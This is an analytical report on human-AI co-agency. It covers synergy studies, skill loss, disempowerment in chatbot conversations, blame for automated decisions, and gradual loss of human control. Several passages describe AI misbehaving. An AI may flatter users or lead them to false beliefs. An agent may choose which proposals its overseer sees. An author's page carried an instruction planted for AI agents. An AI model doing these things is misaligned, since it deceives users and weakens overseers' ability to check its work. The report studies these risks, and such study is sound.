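Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters a great deal because a person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems they analysed. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the time on the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 percent of the time on the birds. The bird pairs came close to that limit, but the review pairs often chose the wrong answer when the right one was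 available.

One way to avoid this problem is to give each partner a separate part of the job. Only 3 of the 106 older experiments did so in advance, too few to learn much from. In the newer analysis, pairs that divided the labour had higher augmentation and synergy, though the studies may have differed in other ways. When the work is divided, each side can do its own part without responding to the other, as in Bratman's "prepackaged" cooperation. If so, one of the more promising ways to raise synergy may involve less mutual adjustment, and so be further from co-agency.

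### Learning to work with an AI

People in these experiments had little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. A radiologist who used the same system for a year would have a better chance to learn when to rely on it, at least if they found out the eventual diagnoses.

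Ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and synergy was somewhat higher in these. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

| | Synergy without feedback (g) | Synergy with feedback (g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback gives people a chance to discover that it was wrong. But no study randomly varied whether people got feedback, and the 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, so the evidence that one-off experiments underestimate synergy is suggestive at best. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This kind of learning may have a limit, because copying an AI that is always better raises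 synergy from −4 to 0 but no higher.

Some people may be better at working with AI than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to separate this skill from being good at the task. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models.

Riedl and Weidmann's method builds on a model that examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions. In its simplest form, a person's ability minus a question's difficulty gives the log-odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance of a correct answer. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, one for working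 alone and one for working with AI. On answers that weren't used to fit the model, this version predicted results better than a version with a single ability.

The correlation between skill when working alone and skill when working with AI was 0.34, so the first accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the second (0.34 squared). Among people who had answered six questions alone, which allows a more precise estimate, the correlation was 0.64 and the share about 41 percent. The two skills seem to be different, but they may be more closely related than the first figure suggests.

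Riedl and Weidmann report "synergy" of 16 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 points with GPT-4o, but they compare the pair with the person alone, which this report calls augmentation. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, Llama 39 percent and GPT-4o 71 percent. The person was usually better than Llama, so augmentation and synergy are about the same for that pair. With GPT-4o, a gain of 24 points would bring the pair to about 80 percent, only 9 points above the model alone. This is still positive synergy, unlike the average in the meta-analyses. Pairs also showed synergy on questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, beating the more accurate partner by an estimated 4.6 points.

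Being able to converse with the AI may have helped. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. They gained only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse than people without AI on every question it got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks and AI systems, though, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

Riedl and Weidmann also had language models rate each person's prompts for signs of thinking about what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but the ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The researchers suspect that people adapted to the AI but the AI did not adapt to them. Their evidence is indirect. General abilities and question difficulty accounted for nearly all the variation they could explain, and they would have expected less regular results if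 both sides had been adapting. If they are right, these pairs achieved synergy without the mutual adjustment that co-agency requires.

### Who did which part of the work

An AI has little opportunity to influence what the work is about when it answers exam questions, but it has more when it helps design a product. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment published in *Organization Science* in 2026, studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble as they spent a day in mid-2024 developing solutions to real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. Expert raters then scored the solutions without knowing which condition each came from.

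| Condition | Quality, compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised average quality by only 0.15, which could be chance. The case for keeping everybody involved is stronger for exceptional solutions, where two people with AI were the only group that clearly beat a person working alone. But the experiment can't show synergy, because nobody had the AI solve the problems by itself. That matters because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text.

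Participants first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Those with AI had better ideas on average, but they picked their best one only about 37 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. The researchers conclude that AI mainly improves the ideas and that human judgment still has value in choosing. This is reasonable, but the people with AI were also using human judgment, and they chose less well. They may have thought less critically about ideas they hadn't produced themselves, or the AI may have flattered them.

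Another result is more relevant to co-agency. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. The company had set the problem, but the AI seems to have influenced what kind of product people proposed. The researchers found this only because they asked the raters to judge how technical each solution was as well as its quality.

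The Procter & Gamble tool was a chatbot that responded only when prompted. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested an AI that could act without being prompted by its human partner. The experiment paired each of 2,234 people with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to decide whether to act. Only the person could submit an ad, and so decide when it was finished.

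| Outcome | Person with agent, compared with two people |
| --- | --- |
| Ads submitted per person | 50% more |
| Rated quality of text (7-point scale) | 0.32 higher |
| Rated quality of images (7-point scale) | 0.14 lower |
| Variety of the ads' text | Lower |
| Messages each person sent | 56% more |
| Direct edits each person made to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text work the partner did | 58%, compared with 50% |

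The first row favours the agent partly because its figure is per person. A team with one person who submits 50 percent more ads per person still submits about a quarter fewer in total than a team of two. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, the two kinds of team got similar results overall.

Ju and Aral describe the coordination with the agent as "more directive than mutual". People mostly told the agent what to do, although it could have acted first at any moment. They also sent it a lot of messages, so the arrangement was closer to the assistive role than to delegation. People who sent a larger share of messages about the task, and fewer social ones, tended to produce better ads with the agent. In teams of two people, output tended to be higher when they sent more social messages. These are correlations, and people who are good at making ads may also be more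 businesslike with an AI.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test environment for agents that can act while the person does. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can edit it or send several messages in a row. The software notifies the agent when the workspace changes, a message arrives, or nothing has happened for a while. The agent can then act, write to the person or wait.

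Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of agents working alone in 86 percent of cases when planning trips, 74 percent when analysing tables of data and 66 percent when writing the related-work sections of research papers. This suggests that the person's involvement improved the result, perhaps because a traveller has preferences that they didn't put in the request. But communication failed in some way in 65 percent of the sessions, and in 40 percent the agent lost track of the situation.

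In a larger test, a language model played the user. The figures for travel planning with GPT-4o show how much depends on what counts as success:

| | Plans finished within the step limit | Quality of finished plans (0 to 1) | Quality if unfinished plans count as 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.52 |
| Agent with simulated user | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.48 |

The pair made better plans than the agent alone when it finished, but it finished less often. The agent alone was therefore the better choice for someone who needed a plan by a deadline.

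These experiments used different comparisons, so their results don't all answer the same question:

| Study | Person alone? | AI alone? | What it can measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riedl and Weidmann | Yes | Yes | Augmentation and synergy |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Yes | No | Augmentation |
| Ju and Aral | No | No | Whether an agent can replace a second person |
| *Collaborative Gym* | No | Yes | Whether adding a person improves on the agent |

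### Why a better score doesn't show co-agency

Synergy isn't sufficient for co-agency, because even a calculator can produce it without being a partner. Suppose a pupil can set up word problems but is careless with arithmetic, and gets 60 out of 100 right. The calculator alone gets none right because it can't read the problems. Together they get 90, a synergy of 30 points.

Doing better together isn't necessary for co-agency either. If the ecologist and the co-agent from the grant example kept responding to each other's good proposals about the funder until they missed the deadline, they would be co-agents but would do worse than either would have alone.

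Collaborative Gym provides some evidence that performance and shared initiative can come apart in practice. It measures how evenly the two sides share initiative by counting the messages that direct the work or establish a common understanding. If the person sends a share p of these messages and the agent sends the rest, the score is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score is 1 if each side sends half of the messages that direct the work, and 0 if one side sends them all. The travel test above averaged 0.42, about what a single session would score if one side sent one in twelve of these messages. In the related-work test, teams with GPT-4-turbo scored 0.00, so one side took almost all the initiative. Yet these teams produced better work than GPT-4-turbo alone (0.63 compared with 0.58) and finished almost as often. The travel teams did worse than GPT-4o alone when unfinished plans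 were counted. This doesn't show that sharing initiative is harmful, because the tasks and models differed and the users were simulated. The score also counts any message that directs the work, whether it concerns the goal or only the next search.

Performance scores also need a fixed standard, which is a problem when the goal changes during the work. The ecologist set out to survey twelve rivers for a national estimate and ended up with six rivers and a regional one. The final application fails by the original standard but may do very well by the new one. However, the ecologist working alone was never trying to meet the new standard, so there is no fair baseline for comparison. An experiment that sets the goal in advance may therefore count an AI's influence on the goal as a mistake. A broader standard would help. For example, reviewers could judge which of two applications describes the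 more worthwhile research, without knowing how the applicants had worked.

### Is collaboration a passing stage?

Synergy does affect whether collaboration will last. If agents become better than people at most tasks, and adding a person usually makes the results worse, employers will have a reason to stop pairing the two. The experiments described in detail above used language models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models raise the score that a pair has to beat.

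Ethan Mollick's 2024 book *Co-Intelligence* recommended working with chatbots as partners, but he now thinks the period of working that way is ending. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (One Useful Thing, 2026), he argues that going back and forth with a chatbot suited earlier models, and that AI companies always wanted to build agents that direct themselves. Coding agents that appeared in late 2025 brought that goal much closer. Mollick still sees plenty of work for people, because AI is much better at some things than others, and he expects them to keep renegotiating which work to hand over.

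Mollick's own work on a new book fits this description. He drafted every chapter himself, partly because AI writes long texts poorly and partly because readers expect a book to contain the author's own views, which would be true even if AI wrote better. By contrast, he gave Claude Code a few instructions for the book's website and had a version he liked within minutes. He also asked AI models to comment on a page aimed at AI agents, which began with an instruction to buy the book for their humans. GPT-5.5 warned that stronger agents might treat the instruction as untrusted, so he changed it. An AI's objection can therefore still change the plan, even as people delegate more and go back and forth with it less.

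Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, dispute that AI naturally develops towards automation. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but argue that researchers could put more effort into systems that work with people, which requires solving different technical problems. One is to build "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can change them. They imagine coding agents that had learned to produce only finished programs, without readable source code. Programmers could use the result but couldn't easily work on it with the agent. They think many other professions are in this position today.

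Slow responses also make it harder to work together with an agent. Unger and Narayanan point out that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating to them rather than having a conversation.

Mollick describes where AI companies are heading, and Unger and Narayanan argue that the companies could go elsewhere. Both claims can be true, but the two sides disagree over whether design can keep people useful as AI improves. Readable steps let a person intervene, but the intervention may not help. Unger and Narayanan also acknowledge that white-box agents require records of human work, and that companies are collecting those records to automate the work.

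Chess is the best-known historical test. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match where both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to how they worked with the machines. By then, the strongest programs could beat leading grandmasters, so people could still add something after the machine had become the better player.

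That advantage has since become hard to find. Chess programs are now far stronger than any person, and in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use them, most games end in draws. We can't tell from a draw whether the person contributed anything. The lack of a clear advantage roughly fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

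But the rules of chess fix the goal, so chess can show only how long people remain useful in carrying out a task. Even if an agent became far better than the ecologist at designing surveys, someone would still have to decide which rivers matter and to whom, and no score settles that. A stronger agent could gain more influence over the decision, because the ecologist would find its proposals harder to argue with.

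## Does shared initiative leave people with more control or less?

An ecologist who can't find a flaw in an agent's proposal can still reject it. Whether that counts as control depends on which of three things we mean by the word, and a person can keep one while losing another. Formal authority is the right to approve, reject or change the work. Practical ability is being able to tell whether the work is good, and to change it if it isn't. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome.

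Suppose an agent at a furniture company watches stock levels and suppliers' prices, and sends a purchasing manager forty proposals a day, such as ordering more screws or switching to a cheaper glue. The manager approves all forty but has time to examine only five. The manager therefore has authority over all forty decisions and is accountable for them, but can judge only an eighth of them. If two of the forty are bad and the manager picks five at random, the chance of examining at least one bad proposal is about 24 percent (1 − 35/40 × 34/39). Picking the five most expensive proposals would probably work better if the bad ones looked important, but a change of glue may look minor.

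Without the agent, the manager might have thought of five changes a day and examined them all. Some of the other thirty-five probably save money. The manager can now make more changes but understands a smaller share of them. Initiative helps shrink that share because the agent sets the pace. A manager who has to ask for each proposal can stop asking when they fall behind, but a proactive agent keeps sending more.

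The company could slow the agent down, or the manager could get better at judging proposals quickly. The second option depends on the manager's skill, which working with AI may affect.

### Learning with an AI that knows the answer

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial of 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which had 14 questions, according to DevClass (2026). It mainly tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind Trio.

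The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary, though a chart in the same summary puts the second figure at about 65. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but this could be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, which is worrying because supervising an AI's code consists largely of noticing its mistakes. Participants without AI ran into more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that they learned by fixing them.

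The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped participants by how they used the AI:

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
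| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The first and fourth groups worked in nearly the same way, except that people in the first group checked their understanding afterwards. This suggests that people can let AI do the writing and still learn. But the first group had only two people, and people who ask follow-up questions may be better learners anyway. The largest of the three high-scoring groups did about as well as people with no AI, so there is little evidence here that AI improved anyone's learning.

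The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. The trial also tested only an assistant that waited for requests. An agent that takes the initiative might fix an error before the programmer notices it, which would remove even more of the practice. It could also teach without being asked, by explaining a mistake instead of fixing it.

### A wider range and a weaker grip

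Anthropic (2025) looked for similar effects among experienced people in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August that year.

The engineers said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of it. They tended to hand over tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check. They generally kept high-level design and decisions that needed "taste", although many expected to hand over more of these as the models improved. The transcripts suggest that they had already begun to do so. The share of Claude Code use that involved design or planning rose from 1 to 10 percent in six months, while the average number of human messages per transcript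 fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

The engineers estimated that without Claude, they wouldn't have done 27 percent of the work it helped them with. Some of this work was outside their field. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see built a complex user interface, to the surprise of the company's designers. Claude had clearly given this engineer more control, since they could now make something they couldn't make before. But they were less able than a designer to tell whether it was good. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", and it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

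Several engineers worried about losing that experience. Using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the skills that heavy use may erode, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them instantly in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. Some deliberately practised without Claude. Others weren't worried, because they thought they could relearn the skills or didn't expect to need them again.

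Engineers also began going to Claude first with questions that colleagues used to answer. This may weaken people's control without any individual engineer noticing. A colleague who answers a question also learns what you are working on, and may object to it. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions go to Claude, which would leave fewer colleagues who know enough about the work to object.

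These are mostly reports by employees about their employer's product, and the survey wasn't anonymous. The people most engaged with Claude may also have been more likely to reply. The study didn't test anyone's skills, so it can't be used to measure how much skill people lost. It is better evidence that people can broaden their skills while losing depth, and that they disagree about whether this matters.

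One reason for the disagreement is that losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if those people needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values, or to act on those values. By this standard, forgetting the names of a library's functions matters little, but being unable to tell whether a program deletes the wrong records matters a great deal, at least until somebody else can reliably check.

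### Handing over judgments

Sharma and colleagues were mainly interested in judgment. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Chat transcripts rarely reveal what somebody's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms:

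- **Reality distortion:** the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the neighbours are spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the AI, for instance by sending the break-up message it wrote.

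They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for each form in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For the other two forms, it occurred in from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations.

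About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent in software development. People who only chat with Claude about their marriage therefore seem to be at higher risk of this kind of disempowerment than the programmers who give it the most autonomy.

Users, not the AI, usually took the initiative in the worrying conversations. They asked "what should I do" or "am I wrong", accepted the answer, and came back for the next one. Keeping an AI in an assistive role, where it only answers questions, therefore doesn't guarantee that people stay in control.

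A conversation with the potential for disempowerment doesn't necessarily involve harm. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may know exactly what they want to say but be writing in a second language. Clear signs of actual disempowerment were rarer, appearing in 0.048 percent of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018 percent for action distortion. In the second group, people had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since most people wouldn't return to a chatbot to report their regrets. The ratings are also fairly rough. Over 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could still rate a moderate case as mild.

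Sharma and colleagues then looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

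Users may simply have liked getting a direct answer, and the data can't show how they would have rated a different one. Still, the result is a problem for any company that trains models on users' immediate approval. It also limits what we can learn from asking people whether they feel in control, because someone who has adopted a false belief from an AI may be very satisfied with the conversation.

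This framework is tricky to apply to co-agency, where a person's goals are supposed to change, as the ecologist's did in the grant example. Sharma and colleagues don't count every change in behaviour as disempowering, and they distinguish shallow preferences from deeper values. If the ecologist's deeper aim was to find out what is happening to insects, and six rivers serve that aim better than twelve, the agent helped. If the agent had argued for six rivers by exaggerating the cost of twelve, the ecologist would have ended up with the same application but less control over it.

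### Testing support for a person's agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how models behave rather than what happens to users. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through action. The benchmark has 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours. The evaluated model replies to each message, and another model, OpenAI's o3, scores the reply by starting at ten and deducting points for specific faults.

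| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of information | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
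| Encourage learning | Asks for help working something out without being told the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a boyfriend or a financial adviser | 33% |

The averages cover 25 models. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, and xAI's were best at correcting misinformation but worst at leaving important decisions to the user. Newer models weren't consistently better. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62 to 81 percent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10 percent. But Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90 percent for Claude 3.5 models to 12 to 24 percent for Claude 4 models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

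The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement), and o3's ratings agreed better with their average (0.58). People evidently have different ideas of what supports agency, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

A good co-agent might not score well on the benchmark. When users ask a model to make a major life decision for them, it typically expresses hesitation and then recommends something, which loses points. The co-agent in the grant example also made recommendations about an important decision, but the ecologist had weeks to challenge them. The benchmark allows each model only one reply, so it can't measure whether a recommendation leads to further discussion.

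### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the cheaper glue was one of the thirty-five proposals the manager had no time to examine before approving, and chairs begin to collapse. The agent's developer had never heard of the glue, and the furniture company's directors didn't choose it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for things they could foresee and control, and Matthias argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody who had enough control to deserve the blame.

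In practice, a person with little control over an automated system often gets the blame when it fails. Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the system and the companies behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

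The purchasing manager is in a similar position. Their approval adds little safety, but it puts a human name on every decision, which could be useful to the company if something goes wrong. I don't think this leaves much of a responsibility gap. Even if nobody is to blame for the glue, which nobody foresaw, whoever gave one manager forty proposals a day is responsible for that arrangement, because they could easily have foreseen that most would go unexamined.

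*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that the word "agent" can misdirect blame. AI researchers usually treat agency as a property that a system has more or less of. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, the paper argues that people attribute agency to each other in social interactions, and that doing so is inseparable from holding someone to account. The same system may count as an agent in one legal or social setting and not in another. Companies may therefore have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from them to an opaque neural network.

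In the ALEX-3 experiment, the "AI employee" label led some managers to shift responsibility from themselves to the AI, which is some evidence for this mechanism. But the managers were dividing up responsibility in a survey. Nobody tested whether a court or a customer would do the same, or whether the label protects the company that built the AI.

The reply is that ignoring an agent's initiative also hides who did what. If the company calls its agent a tool, its records will show that the manager changed the glue, but not that the agent found the supplier, wrote the case for switching and sent it at five o'clock with thirty others. This makes the manager look more responsible than they were, which creates the crumple zone that Elish described. An investigator would also have no reason to ask who set the agent up to favour low prices.

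Both sides could accept a record showing that the agent proposed the change, the manager approved it without examining it, and a named director chose the agent's settings. Saying that the agent started something describes the order of events, and doesn't imply that the agent should be held responsible for the result, just as we don't hold a smoke alarm responsible for a needless evacuation.

### The dispute of November 2026

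AI companies' leaders have argued about control in broader terms. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. As Mills describes it, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

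Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rivals took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." His colleague Dean Ball had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. Ball said in a lecture that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not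 because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he saw large benefits in letting AI do such tasks, but would accept limits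 on AI that builds new AI systems too autonomously and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans like "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its original story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

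Altman and Amodei have each publicly called handing society's government or future to AI "a terrible idea", though they may expect different outcomes.

The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks, because accident statistics can show that a car drives better than a person but not where the person should go. Life-critical decisions often depend on both how well something is done and what the person wants. An AI might predict better than any doctor how long a patient will live with and without an operation, but the patient still has to decide whether four extra months are worth spending two of them in hospital.

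Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks has a similar difficulty, because a lot of power lies between the two. An AI that leads a research group decides which questions are worth asking, which is more than completing a task but less than governing a country. Most of the planning decisions discussed in this report also lie in between. Promising to keep AI out of government or to preserve human agency doesn't settle who should make those decisions.

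### Sharing control or losing it

The dispute is mostly about whether people should hand over power on purpose. The purchasing manager lost control without anyone deciding that they should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to society as a whole, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part.
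2. As AI becomes a more competitive alternative, decision-makers come under pressure to involve people less.
3. Those who resist the pressure lose out to those who don't.
4. People's influence shrinks until they can no longer get it back.

The third step is the most doubtful. A furniture company that examines every proposal will be slower than one that approves them unread, but it will sell fewer defective chairs. Careful companies could win where mistakes are expensive and show up quickly, but they are more likely to lose where mistakes take years to appear or harm someone other than the customer. Governments could penalize carelessness, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their wealth to influence governments.

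Co-agency and a gradual loss of control can look the same day to day. In both, the agent proposes things unasked, the goal sometimes changes, and the person usually agrees. They differ in what would happen if the agent were wrong. In co-agency, the person has a reasonable chance of noticing the error, because they understand the work well enough or can consult someone who does, and their objection changes what the agent does next. The ecologist who refused a one-year pilot because insect numbers vary too much met both conditions. The manager can change what the agent does by objecting to any of the forty proposals, but has a reasonable chance of noticing an error in only five of them.

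The person also needs some say over the arrangement, such as how many proposals the agent sends and what it may do without asking. Suppose the company tries to help the manager by having the agent send only its five most important proposals and handle the other thirty-five itself. The manager's oversight would look perfect because they could examine everything they approve, but the agent would decide what is important, and a change of glue could be among the thirty-five. The manager would have more control if they wrote the rule for sorting the proposals and used one of their five daily examinations to check something the agent had handled alone.

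People can give up much of their work without losing control in this sense. An engineer can stop writing code by hand, and a manager can stop ordering screws. They lose control when they can no longer tell whether they should take the work back, or when nobody is left who could do it.

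## How could a shift to co-agency be detected?

The purchasing manager who approves forty proposals a day and the ecologist who argues with an agent about rivers could leave similar logs. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to find out where the goals came from and what happens when somebody objects. They have already built most of the instruments for this, though usually for other purposes. Unless a source is named, the numbers in the calculations and study design below are invented for illustration.

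### What would have to change

Under the working definition, a relationship that had moved from assistance or delegation to co-agency would differ in four ways, each with an observable sign that can be misleading.

| Change | What to observe | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent originates goals or changes of plan, and the person takes them up | Differences between the goal at the start and at the end, and who first proposed each one | Dated statements of the goal, and session logs | The person may have had the idea already, or hinted at it last week |
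| Influence runs both ways | Whether the agent's proposals change the person's goal, and whether the person's objections change the agent's plan | Experiments that withhold proposals or objections | An agent that gives in to every objection looks responsive |
| Each side repairs misunderstandings | Who notices a misunderstanding, and whether the next steps fit the correction | Session logs, and misunderstandings that researchers stage | A pair with few repairs may understand each other well, or may not be checking |
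| The pattern lasts | The same measures on comparable tasks, months apart | A study that follows the same people | People who dislike the agent drop out |

The logs would need more detail than Anthropic's decision classifier provides, because the classifier credits each decision to one side. A better record would list separately who proposed a change, who revised it and who approved it. In the grant example, it would list the six rivers as the agent's proposal, revised after the ecologist objected and approved by the ecologist.

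The initiative score that Shao and colleagues used in Collaborative Gym needs a similar change. Suppose the agent and the ecologist each send 50 of the 100 messages that direct a project. The agent's messages are all about which files to open, while the ecologist makes all eight changes to the goal. The score is 1, meaning an even split, if it counts all the messages, but 0 if it counts only changes to the goal.

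There is already some evidence about how people handle repair. Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7 percent of the Claude.ai conversations they studied, and users actively tried to recover in 78.7 percent of those. The second figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and co-agency also requires the agent to notice when it has misunderstood. Researchers could test this by giving the agent notes in which "site" means a whole river, in a project where it would naturally read the word as a single sampling point. They could then record who notices the misunderstanding first and whether the agent corrects the work it has already done.

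### Why the easy numbers are ambiguous

Products already log how long an agent runs, how often people approve its actions and how often they accept its suggestions. A long run, as in the coding sessions, can follow either a precise instruction or a vague one. A 98 percent approval rate might mean that the agent's actions match what the user wants, that the user has stopped reading, or that the product requires approval for trivial steps. If the product stopped requiring approval for those steps, the rate would probably fall immediately, even though the relationship between user and agent would be the same.

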